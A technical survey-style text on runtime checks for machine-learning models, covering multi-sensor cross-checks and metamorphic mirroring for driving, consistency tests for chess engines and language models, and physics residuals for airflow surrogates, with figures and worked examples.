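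These percentages probably overstate how many nearby hazards the detectors miss. They include distant and partly hidden objects, and an object counted as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true one enough, so some "missed" objects were detected but located inaccurately. The percentages also depend on the detectors used, and stronger detectors leave a smaller share of objects that neither finds.

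The figures also don't cover reported objects that aren't there, which a second sensor may be better at exposing. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports a trial on a test vehicle in which the camera model classified a poster as a truck. The lidar model did not assign the poster to any vehicle class, so comparing the two outputs revealed the mismatch. The trial was qualitative and produced no detection or false-alarm rates. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a similar monitor on a model car, which shows green when the two object lists agree and red when they don't.

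Bad weather could make cameras and lidar miss the same objects more often, because fog scatters the light both rely on. Radar is much less sensitive to fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that adds artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data and labels each affected frame. Engineers could use it to measure how many faults a check catches, including faults that occur together, which earlier studies rarely tested.

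### Which sensor is wrong

A disagreement between a camera and a radar does not show which one to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests, as an optional addition, predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion, and using that prediction as extra evidence.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) contains a fuller test, on the Apollo driving software in a simulator. The software produces four lists of obstacles: one each from the camera, the lidar and the radar, and one that combines them. For each of the six pairs of lists, the monitor asks three questions about the area that both cover:

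- Do the lists contain the same number of obstacles?
- Are matching obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching obstacles have the same class, such as car or pedestrian?

Equal object counts are weak evidence that two sensors agree. If the lidar misses a pedestrian but reports a nonexistent one across the road, its count is still right. The distance test may catch this error by pairing the real pedestrian with the false one and finding them too far apart. If the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, all three tests comparing them pass, and catching the error depends on the radar.

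The best method for combining the 18 results classified 93.3% of possible faults correctly as present or absent. A rule that always blamed the less reliable source, according to a fixed ranking, classified 92.4% correctly. Adding comparisons between successive moments raised the best result only to 93.6%. The test sets had only about 160 cases each, so these differences are weak evidence that the more elaborate methods work better.

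The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for tests that each compare two components. Identifying κ faulty components with certainty requires at least 2κ + 1 components in total and enough tests between them, so one fault takes three components and two faults take five. As with the altimeters, two wrong readings outvote one right one. The combined list in Apollo is not an independent fourth source, because the software computes it from the other three.

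### Looking for misses over time

A learned monitor can use several frames without waiting for an object to return. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a lidar detector has missed anything on the road ahead. The network uses summaries of the detector's internal activity over four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. They tested it on 6,019 nuScenes frames, 918 of which contained a missed object.

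When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. A version that used only one frame flagged 81.8% of them, so the extra frames helped a little. Setting the monitor to catch only half of the frames with a miss would lower the false-alarm rate to 23.9%, but only about 27% of the alarms would be correct, because frames without a miss are much more common.

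A monitor that treated low detector confidence as a warning of a missed object did worse than chance. A missed object has no confidence score, and frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

The hand-written assertions have far higher precision than TRIM, partly because they respond only to a few obvious patterns, while TRIM has to judge every frame, including those where the detector's output looks normal. TRIM's final stage takes 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarize the detector's activity. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as a standalone alarm.

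### The radar signature a car should give

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) tests a prediction against the radar measurements it was based on, rather than comparing frames or sensors. A neural network predicts a car's position, size and heading (the direction it faces) from a single frame of radar points. Just before a crash, an error in the heading can make the car's estimated path wrong, and there may be no time to collect more frames.

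A physical model then calculates what the radar should have measured if the prediction were right. It works out which sides of the car face the sensor and divides the outer 30 centimetres of the predicted box into cells 10 centimetres wide. For each cell, it computes how many points the radar should detect and how strong the reflection should be, given the distance and the angle at which the radar beam meets the surface. Wheels produce extra points because the radar separates reflections by speed and different parts of a rolling tyre move at different speeds.

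The method compares three features of the expected and measured signatures: where the points lie, how many there are in each part of a side, and how strong they are. It measures each difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the share of the distribution that moves, multiplied by how far it moves. For two distributions over a row of cells, the distance is

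W = Δ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|,

where Δ is the width of a cell, and Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of the two distributions that lie in cell i or earlier.

Suppose the model predicts half of the points in the first cell and half in the second, but the radar measures half in the second and half in the third. Moving each predicted half by one cell, or 10 centimetres, makes the two distributions match, so the distance is 10 centimetres. If the radar's points in the third cell were in the thirteenth instead, the distance would be 60 centimetres. A cell-by-cell comparison would give the same result in both cases because it ignores how far apart the cells are.

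The method repeats this comparison for 21 headings, ranging from 10 degrees left of the prediction to 10 degrees right of it. For each feature, it rescales the distances so that the best heading scores 0 and the worst scores 1. It then adds the three scores and picks the heading with the lowest total. In one test frame, the network's predicted heading scored about 1.7 out of a possible 3, and the best match was 6 degrees away.

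The method replaces the network's heading with the one that fits best, but it doesn't raise an alarm. An engineer could add one that goes off when the size of the correction exceeds a tolerance, but the physical model isn't very exact. When Engert and colleagues supplied the true position and heading in 7,324 frames, the method still changed the heading by 3.35 degrees on average. The tolerance would have to be well above that to avoid frequent false alarms.

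On 1,192 other real radar frames, the correction reduced the average heading error by about 19%, from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees. The share of frames with an error of at least 5 degrees fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the share with an error below 2 degrees rose from 34.5% to 41.8%. Engert and colleagues do not report how many headings the correction made worse. The correction can't fully fix an error of more than 10 degrees, and the network was off by more than 11 degrees in about 5% of the frames.

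Engert and colleagues give no run time, although the method is meant for the moments before a crash and has to evaluate 21 headings per frame. All 1,192 test frames show the same car, indoors and within 25 metres of a stationary radar. Each drive has roughly 120 frames, so the test may cover only about ten drives. They tuned the model's constants to this sensor, and they expect less accurate corrections when the radar detects only one side of a car and no wheels.

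### A general rule against a model of one sensor

The flicker assertion relies on a fact about objects in general, so engineers can use it with almost any video detector once they have chosen a time limit. The radar model needs constants specific to each sensor, but it can detect a different kind of error. If a detector finds a car in every frame but always gets its heading wrong by 8 degrees, the car doesn't flicker, and its box may still overlap the box from another sensor. The radar model can detect this error because the heading affects which surfaces reflect the signal and how strongly.

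However, the radar method is poorly suited to rejecting a car that does not exist. It converts each distribution to shares before comparing them, so four measured points can match as well as forty if they are spread the same way. It also picks the best of 21 headings even when none fits well. A second sensor or a few more frames would be more likely to reveal the false car.

Neither design can find a car that the detectors never report. Without a box, nothing can flicker and the radar model has nothing to test, and if every sensor's detector misses the car, the detectors don't disagree. A check for missed cars would have to start from the measurements, for example by looking for radar points that don't match any predicted box. It would also have to distinguish a second car from echoes, because the radar study's example frame contains points outside and behind the car that come from signals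 bouncing off other surfaces.

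## Mirrored inputs: a lane-keeping car and a chess engine

A camera and a radar give a car two views of the same scene. Many machines have only one sensor and one model, but engineers can still get a second answer by altering the input. If a road bends left in a camera image, it bends right in the mirrored image, so the steering angle should change sign. To test this symmetry during use, engineers transform the latest input, run the model again on the transformed copy, and compare the two answers.

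Software testers usually make such comparisons before release, on inputs they have collected or invented. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out that a check during use tests the system on the inputs it actually receives, so nobody has to predict them. The main remaining difficulty is choosing what to test for.

### Steering in a mirror

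Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built a check of this kind for vehicles that steer themselves along a lane. Their monitor, MarMot, mirrors a copy of each camera image and passes it through the same steering network. Only the answer to the original image reaches the wheels. If the network returns the steering value s for the original and s′ for the mirrored copy, then s′ should equal −s. MarMot scores the disagreement as

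u = |−s − s′|.

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the network returns 0.30 for a right-hand bend. For the mirrored image, it should return −0.30. If it returns −0.25, the score is 0.05. If it returns 0.10, the car would steer right in both versions of the bend, and the score is 0.40.

A single odd frame may not matter, so MarMot computes a weighted sum of the scores of the last ten frames. The newest frame has full weight, the one before it half, the one before that a third, and so on down to a tenth. MarMot raises an alarm if this sum exceeds 1.1 times the largest sum from seven laps of normal driving. For example, if that largest sum was 0.50, the threshold is 0.55. A steady score of 0.05 gives a sum of about 0.15. One frame at 0.40 raises the sum to just under 0.50, which is below the threshold, and two in a row raise it to 0.67, which sets off the alarm.

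Seven laps provide little data for setting a threshold. Under the conformal rule, using the largest of seven values guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one new lap in eight, provided the new laps resemble the old ones. The extra 10% lowers that rate by an unknown amount.

Ayerdi and colleagues tried five metamorphic relations, each as a separate monitor. In the first four, the steering should stay almost the same:

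- Reduce the brightness, by subtracting 77 from every pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255.
- "Increase the contrast", by setting the colour saturation of every pixel to 50 out of 255.
- Add noise, by changing each pixel value by up to 20%.
- Blur the image slightly.
- Mirror the image, which should reverse the steering.

The second relation's name is misleading, because saturation is the vividness of a colour, not its contrast. The researchers inspected the altered images by eye and confirmed that the networks could still drive on them in normal conditions.

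### A rover on a taped track

The main test used a LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. After training on about 13,300 images, its network drove 30 laps on each of two new circuits without leaving the track. Ayerdi and colleagues then made the robot fail by applying filters such as fog, blur and noise to the camera image, covering the tape, shining a flashlight and placing obstacles. They also swapped in badly trained networks, including some whose training data had random steering angles for 15% or 20% of the images.

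Each recording ends when the rover leaves the track. The researchers replayed the recordings to each monitor and counted a detection if the monitor raised an alarm before that point. A second test used DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, in a driving simulator with rain, fog, snow and changing daylight.

They compared MarMot with three other kinds of monitor. SelfOracle compresses and rebuilds each camera image, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. An ensemble runs ten steering networks and measures how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 16 times, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the answers vary. In the table, each pair of rover figures shows the results for the two circuits in order.

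| Monitor | Rover: failures from image filters | Rover: failures from faulty networks | Simulator: failures from weather | Simulator: failures from faulty networks | Simulator: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 35%, 65% | 100%, 100% | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| Changed saturation | 6%, 4% | 77%, 77% | 17% | 88% | 20% |
| SelfOracle, best version | 17%, 27% | 12%, 9% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
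| Ensemble | 31%, 37% | 53%, 33% | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% | 17% | 46% | 20% |

On the rover, mirroring did best in every column. It caught four of the nine failures from physical disturbances on the first circuit and five of nine on the second, while no other method caught more than 18%. Its advantage was largest for faulty networks, probably because it tests what the network does with an image. SelfOracle checks only the image, which looks normal until the rover has drifted off course.

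The ranking changed in the simulator. Mirroring caught fewer than half of the failures from faulty networks, while the saturation relation, which had been nearly useless against image filters, caught 88%. The best version of SelfOracle caught every weather failure, but it had caught no faulty networks on the rover. Because the best relation varied, MarMot's best figures come from choosing the relation after seeing the results. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest combining several relations or choosing one in preliminary tests on each vehicle. If a combination raises an alarm whenever any one of its relations does, it will have at least as many false alarms as the worst of them.

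The monitors had less time to detect outside disturbances than faulty networks. The rover left the track an average of 5 to 7 seconds after an outside disturbance began, but with a faulty network it drove for 20 to 40 seconds first. When Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm to come one or two seconds before the failure, all the monitors did much worse on outside disturbances. MarMot's results for faulty networks barely changed, even when the alarm had to come four seconds before the failure.

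### Alarms on laps that ended well

In normal driving, mirroring raised no false alarms on the rover's first circuit and three on the second, a rate of about 10%. The simulator's 20% rate comes from only two false alarms, but its normal images were from the network's training data, where false alarms should be rare.

Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded laps with either weaker filters or less faulty networks, in which the rover stayed on the track. Mirroring still raised an alarm on 50% of the filtered laps on the first circuit and 8% on the second. With the mildly faulty networks, the figures were 53% and 23%. These are false alarms if the aim is to predict that the rover will leave the track, but whoever maintains the rover might want to know that its network is faulty.

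A higher threshold would have solved the problem for faulty networks, because those that left the track had higher mirroring scores than those that didn't. With filters on the first circuit, no threshold would have worked well. A randomly chosen failed recording scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The check needs only one image flip and one extra run of the steering network. Total processor use on the rover was 52–55% with MarMot's relations, compared with 40–45% for the ensemble and the lightest versions of SelfOracle, and 74% for Monte Carlo dropout. A new image arrives every 0.1 seconds, and all of MarMot's relations finished within that time except added noise, which took 0.169 seconds, apparently because of inefficient code. A network that carries information over from earlier frames would need more work, because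 the monitor would have to store that information separately for the mirrored images.

### Errors that cancel in the mirror

Let t be the correct steering value, e the network's error on the original image and e′ its error on the mirrored one. Then s = t + e and s′ = −t + e′, so the score is

u = |e + e′|.

If a network steers too far to the right by 0.1 in every image, then e = e′ = 0.1 and the score is 0.2, twice the error. But the check misses a network that always turns half as sharply as it should. Such a network returns 0.15 in a bend that needs 0.30 and −0.15 in the mirrored bend, so the score is zero and the check raises no alarm, even though the car runs wide in both bends.

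The score also can't show which answer is wrong. It is 0.40 whether the network misjudges only the real image or only the mirrored copy by 0.40. Ayerdi and colleagues argue that a large disagreement is a warning either way, because the two images are very similar. That is reasonable on a taped track, where the mirrored image shows another plausible track. On a public road, mirroring reverses the writing on signs and puts oncoming traffic on the other side, so a network that has only driven on the right might misjudge the mirrored image even when it steers correctly on the real one.

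For some tasks the relation is false. Mirroring is a fair test of lane keeping if the camera is in the middle of the vehicle, but Ayerdi and colleagues note that it fails for overtaking, which is usually allowed on one side only. A car that does both would have to turn off the mirror check before overtaking, though the brightness and blur relations might still apply.

A model can also pass the check automatically because of how it computes its answer. Suppose engineers steer by half the difference between the two outputs, (s − s′)/2. Mirroring the input swaps s and s′, so the combined answer changes sign exactly and the score is always zero. The error in the combined answer is (e − e′)/2. This method therefore removes a constant pull to the right, but it doesn't correct a car that turns half as sharply as it should.

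Combining the two answers can also spoil a correct one. If the network returns 0.30 for the original image and 0.10 for the mirrored image, the combined value is 0.10. If 0.30 was right, the car's steering is now off by 0.20. Engineers who combine the answers should therefore calculate u first, which takes no further runs of the network.

### Chess positions that should have the same value

A person can see whether a rover has left its track, but nobody can say with authority whether one of the best chess engines has evaluated a particular position correctly, because these engines play far better than any human. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore looked for pairs of evaluations that could not both be right. They mainly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player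 to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win).

Four rules supplied the pairs:

- **Board symmetry.** Rotating the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting it across either axis or either diagonal, should leave the value unchanged. Fluri and colleagues applied this only to positions without pawns or castling rights. Pawns move in one direction, so a quarter turn would send them sideways, and castling requires the king and rook to be on particular squares. (A left-right reflection alone is compatible with pawns, but not with castling.)
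- **Colour swap.** Exchanging the two players' positions should leave the value unchanged for the player to move. This works with pawns and castling, provided that the castling rights and the turn to move are exchanged too.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that the engine considers best should hardly change the value.

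The last two rules compare successive positions from a game instead of transforming a single position. In the main experiment, Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. The table gives the share of tests in which two values differed by more than the stated amount when they should have matched.

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
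| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations were rare. In about 180 of the positions in the symmetry test, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5, which is half the difference between a draw and a certain win. In one example, turning or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. In another, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

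The rows are not directly comparable. For the symmetry test, Fluri and colleagues generated random positions with eight pieces, which look little like master games, and took the largest difference across seven transformations. The other tests used positions from real games and a single comparison each.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest disagreement, found up to nine times as many large violations as random sampling. Violation rates from ordinary games may therefore be too low for a system whose opponent is deliberately looking for violations.

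Fluri and colleagues also applied the approach to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI has since replaced. They asked each model for the probability of a future event and, separately, of its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 52.6%. In a bail experiment, for 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail but approved it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.

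### Checking every move

These experiments evaluated the models but did not monitor them in use. The chess tests took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor. To run the colour-swap test before every move, an engine would have to evaluate each position twice. Checking all seven board symmetries would require eight evaluations and would be possible only in the rare positions without pawns. The forced-move rule would help little, because the engine has to play the move anyway.

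In a timed game, running two evaluations halves the time for each. The recommended-move results suggest that this would make evaluations less reliable. The engine's own best move changed its evaluation by more than 0.1 in 1.5% of cases with a search of 800 positions, and in 2.6% with 400. The disagreements that the second evaluation would detect are rare in ordinary games, where the colour-swap values differed by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of positions. A timed engine would probably do better to use the time to search further. Where there is no clock, the second evaluation is easier to justify, and an alarm could trigger a longer search.

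*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a way to avoid the second run. Its monitors compare each new decision of a deployed model with the model's past decisions on similar inputs, and report a violation if the decisions are very different. The extra work is searching the stored cases. But such a monitor can compare only inputs that have occurred, so it has no comparison for a situation unlike any before. It could test a left-hand bend against its mirror image only if the car had driven both and the monitor treated them as related.

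### Language models that check their own answers

Some relations for language models work like mirroring. If a model's input states that one person is another's parent, swapping the two names should reverse the relationship in its output. *From Untestable to Testable* gives a similar example.

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into MetaQA, a check on individual answers, in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. The model gives a short answer, then writes several rewordings and several negations of it. In separate queries, the same model judges whether each statement is true. If it rejects the rewordings or accepts the negations, MetaQA scores the original answer as likely false. With five rewordings and five negations, this takes about 12 extra queries per answer.

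MetaQA detected false answers better than SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks the same question repeatedly and looks for disagreement. In one example, a model kept repeating a false answer to a legal question, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a score of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then rejected every reworded version of its own answer, and MetaQA gave it a score of 1. MetaQA is still far from reliable. With the small model Mistral-7B, MetaQA's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.435, against 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. At 0.435, either more than half of the alarms were false or more than half of the false answers went undetected, or both.

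According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, such methods assume that a model giving a false answer will be inconsistent across related inputs. But a model that has firmly learned a false fact can repeat it consistently, like the car that turns half as sharply in both directions. The survey also covers MetaRAG, which compares altered versions of an answer with retrieved documents. These documents provide evidence from outside the model, so the comparison is more likely to expose a consistent mistake.

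Violations are also weaker evidence of a fault in language tasks than in chess. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the others came from limits of the method, such as an altered text that no longer meant the same thing.

### Making forecasts agree

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether enforcing consistency makes answers more accurate. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the violation is

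V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as their tolerance. For 89% and 1%, whose sum also misses 100% by ten points, it is about 0.06, because the same gap matters more near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the tolerance on more than half of such pairs.

They then built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. For example, it would change 50% and 60% to about 45% and 55%. In tests with GPT-4o mini, this improved consistency on the rules it enforced, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. Repeating the adjustment over several rounds was also expensive. More consistent forecasters did tend to be more accurate, so the checks can help to choose between models even if enforcing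 them doesn't improve a given model. However, a forecaster can pass several of the checks without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to every question.

### A robot that does the task twice

Two of MarMot's developers later worked on a study of robots that follow instructions in everyday language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) simulated two robots, controlled by five models, doing tasks such as picking up an apple. They reworded the instruction, added an irrelevant object, changed the lighting, negated the instruction or moved the target. The robot's hand should follow nearly the same path after any of the first three changes and a different path after either of the last two. They ran 9,320 pairs of original and altered tasks, with tolerances of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres for the distance between paths.

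The simulator also recorded whether the robot achieved its goal, which makes it possible to calculate how well the violations matched failed tasks.

| Tolerance | Altered runs that failed: share with a violation | Altered runs that succeeded: share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 85% | 70% |
| 20 cm | 59% | 40% |
| 30 cm | 33% | 18% |

A tight tolerance caught most failures but also raised an alarm on most successful runs. Some of those alarms were useful, because the simulator counts a run as successful if the robot achieves its goal, even if it bumps into things or moves unsteadily.

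False alarms are a more serious problem for use at run time. Valle and colleagues deliberately started only from original runs that had succeeded, so every failed task in the table happened in the altered run. If the comparison had been used to check those original runs, it would have raised alarms on 25% to 77% of them, depending on the tolerance. The comparison also needs the whole path, and each run took between 7.5 and 35 seconds on average. By contrast, MarMot needs only a second steering value, which the network can compute before the next image arrives.

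## Predicted airflow tested against the equations of fluid motion

The equations of fluid motion relate the velocity and pressure at each point to the values around it, so a single predicted airflow can be checked against them. A check that uses a mirrored image has to compare two answers.

A classical solver finds the flow around a wing by dividing the air into small cells and adjusting the values in each until the equations of fluid motion hold closely enough everywhere, which can take hours for a single shape. A surrogate model predicts the whole flow in one pass without checking it against the equations, so a bad prediction can look much like a good one. Substituting the prediction into the equations afterwards tests whether they hold closely enough.

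### A residual in every cell

NeuroForge, the system that Jabbary and Ghanavati built, does this for steady, two-dimensional flow. For each cell of a 128 × 128 grid, the surrogate predicts the horizontal velocity u, the vertical velocity v, the pressure p (divided by the air's density) and an extra viscosity νₜ that represents turbulence. At low speeds air hardly compresses, so as much must leave each cell as enters it:

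r₁ = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0.

This is the balance at the water junction, written for a point in space. A second equation covers horizontal momentum:

r₂ = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − (ν + νₜ)(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = 0.

The first two terms give the air's acceleration as it moves to a place where the velocity is different. The others give the effects of pressure and friction, where ν is the ordinary viscosity of air. A third equation does the same for vertical momentum.

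The check estimates the derivatives from neighbouring cells. Suppose the cells are 1 centimetre wide and the horizontal velocity is 50 metres per second in the cell to the left and 52 in the cell to the right. The centres of those two cells are 0.02 metres apart, so ∂u/∂x is 2 divided by 0.02, or 100 per second. If the vertical velocity is 3 metres per second in the cell below and 1 in the cell above, ∂v/∂y is −100 per second and the residual is zero. If the surrogate instead predicts 2 for the cell above, ∂v/∂y is −50 and the residual is 50 per second, so more air leaves the cell than enters it.

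NeuroForge combines the three residuals in each cell and averages the result over the flow to get one score per prediction. In the test flows, turbulence supplies about 84% of the total viscosity, so the check relies heavily on turbulent viscosity, which the surrogate itself predicts.

### How much error a small residual can hide

The airflow equations are nonlinear, but a linear system is enough to show how a residual relates to an error. Suppose the true solution u satisfies Au = b, where the matrix A and the vector b are known, and the surrogate predicts û. The residual is r = b − Aû and the error is e = u − û. Because b = Au,

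r = Au − Aû = Ae, so e = A⁻¹r and ‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖‖r‖.

Here ‖e‖ is the length of the vector e, and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which A⁻¹ can stretch any vector.

Let A be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. An error of (0.01, 0) then gives a residual of (0.01, 0), and an error of (0, 1) gives a residual of (0, 0.01). Both residuals have size 0.01, but the second error is 100 times as large as the first. The bound must cover the larger error, so with ‖A⁻¹‖ = 100 it guarantees only that the error is at most 1. Ranking predictions by their residuals can also put them in the wrong order. An error of (0.1, 0) gives a residual of size 0.1, ten times the residual from the error of (0, 1), although the error itself is one tenth the size.

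*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to nonlinear equations near their solution. It lists low-viscosity fluids among the systems where a large error can produce only a tiny residual, and air has low viscosity. An error that adds the same amount to the pressure everywhere doesn't change the residuals at all, because the airflow equations contain only differences in pressure.

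A tolerance that suits one case may also be wrong for another. If the second entry of A were 0.1 instead of 0.01, a residual of (0, 0.01) would mean an error of 0.1 instead of 1. Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*, faced this problem when they used residuals to choose which simulations to add to a training set. They divided each residual by that of a true solution with similar physical constants, such as viscosity. They warn that this scaling gets harder when the constants vary widely.

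### Ranking predictions by their residuals

A residual can still be useful if predictions with large residuals usually have large errors. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this on AirfRANS, a public set of about 1,000 simulated flows around wing sections, with 800 flows for training and 200 for testing. They used three kinds of network: a Fourier neural operator, which represents the flow on a regular grid as a sum of waves; Transolver, which relates groups of points to each other; and MeshGraphNet, which passes information between neighbouring points. They also trained a Fourier neural operator on DeepCFD, a set of non-turbulent flows around circles, squares and rhombi, and tested it on the largest shapes, which they had kept out of training.

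The table gives the rank correlation between residual and true error. It is 1 if sorting the predictions by residual puts them in the same order as sorting them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Network | Test flows | Rank correlation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Wing sections | 0.40 | 3 |
| Transolver | Wing sections | 0.61 | 5 |
| MeshGraphNet | Wing sections | 0.85 | 3 |
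| Fourier neural operator | Large blunt shapes | 0.77 | 3 |

The correlation was always positive but varied a lot in strength. MeshGraphNet's high correlation comes partly from the wide spread of its errors, which makes them easier to rank. The Fourier network's correlation fell to 0.31 when the wings met the air at angles outside the training range, which is when a warning would be most useful.

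The training objective also affected the correlation. The Fourier network in the first row was trained with a penalty for large residuals. Without the penalty, its correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.61. A likely reason is that the penalty trains a network to satisfy the equations even when its answers are wrong, which leaves less for the check to detect.

A user who has to decide which predictions to reject is better served by a measure of how well the residual picks out the worst tenth of cases. Jabbary and Ghanavati report this as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen case from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the wing sections, the AUROC was 0.87 for the residual, 0.89 for the disagreement among five separately trained Transolvers, and 0.91 for the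 two combined. With only 20 bad cases among the 200, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

If a user knew the true errors, rejecting the 10% of predictions with the largest errors would lower the average error of the rest by the greatest possible amount. Rejecting the 10% with the worst residuals achieved about 67% of that reduction, and rejecting the 10% with the worst combined scores achieved about 91%. The absolute gain was small because the predictions were already good. Using the combined score lowered the average relative error from 0.40% to 0.35%.

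The residual is much worse at showing where in a flow the error lies. Within a single prediction, its rank correlation with the error was only 0.17 across individual cells and 0.32 across blocks of 16 × 16 cells. The check also excludes the cells next to the wing, where errors tend to be concentrated, because the jump to zero velocity inside the solid would distort the derivatives there.

In another trial, Jabbary and Ghanavati used a Transolver trained on wings to predict the flow around a cylinder. The prediction was visibly wrong, and far from the cylinder its residual, adjusted for air speed, was about seven times as high as for wings. A map of the residual also showed a bright ring around the cylinder, but good predictions for wings had the same ring, so the ring alone was not evidence that the prediction had failed there.

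Computing the residuals, the score and an error band took 1.13 milliseconds per flow on one processor thread. The prediction and a learned correction took 3.8 seconds, partly because of slow data conversion, and the original simulation took about 25 minutes on 16 processor cores. Running five Transolvers to measure their disagreement took 10.1 seconds. The residual alone therefore gives two thirds of the possible benefit with almost no extra computing, while most of the remaining third takes about five times as much computing as a single prediction.

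### The correct flow has a residual too

In NeuroForge's airflow check, even the reference flows have a nonzero residual, averaging 0.19 over the 200 test cases, so changing a prediction until its residual is as small as possible is the wrong way to repair it. The reference flows have this residual because the check is approximate. Its grid has 16,384 cells, while each AirfRANS solution has at least 160,000 points. The layer of slow air along the wing is thinner than one cell, and the check leaves out a term for turbulence that varies from place to place.

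By contrast, a uniform wind that blows straight through the wing has a residual of exactly zero, because its velocity and pressure are the same everywhere and every derivative vanishes. The basic score omits the condition that air must be still at the wing's surface. Jabbary and Ghanavati added a penalty for breaking that condition, but even then the uniform wind scored better than the reference flow, at 0.07 against 0.19.

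Their theorem explains how the same residual can rank predictions well and still be a poor guide to repairing them. If d is the predicted flow minus the reference flow, then for small d

r ≈ r* + Ld,

where r* is the residual of the reference flow and L gives the change in residual for each change in the flow. Take a single number, with r* = 0.2 and L = 1. Predictions that are too high by 1 and by 3 have residuals of 1.2 and 3.2, so the residual ranks them correctly. But a perfect prediction has a residual of 0.2, while one that is too low by 0.2 has a residual of zero. Minimizing the residual would therefore turn the perfect prediction into a wrong one. The theorem assumes that r* is not zero, which the measurements on the test flows confirm. It then proves that the reference flow does not minimize the residual, and that some small changes near it lower the residual while raising the error.

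The experiments are consistent with this, although they did not directly minimize the residual of a finished prediction. In one, a second network, trained on reference flows, repeatedly adjusted a surrogate's prediction. After three rounds, the mean squared error in horizontal velocity had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54. Only one trained model was tested, but the result shows that a prediction can improve while its residual gets worse. Comparing training with and without the residual penalty is a more direct test of aiming for a small residual. Removing the penalty lowered the Fourier network's squared error in horizontal velocity from 3.48 to 2.00 but doubled its squared error in pressure at the wing's surface.

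Jabbary and Ghanavati also tested the residual as an acceptance gate, which applies a correction only if it does not raise the residual. If the full correction fails, the gate tests half of it, then a quarter, and so on. In 600 trials with Transolver, the gate accepted a full or partial correction 99.8% of the time. The accepted correction reduced the true error in 89% of cases, with a median reduction of 5.8%.

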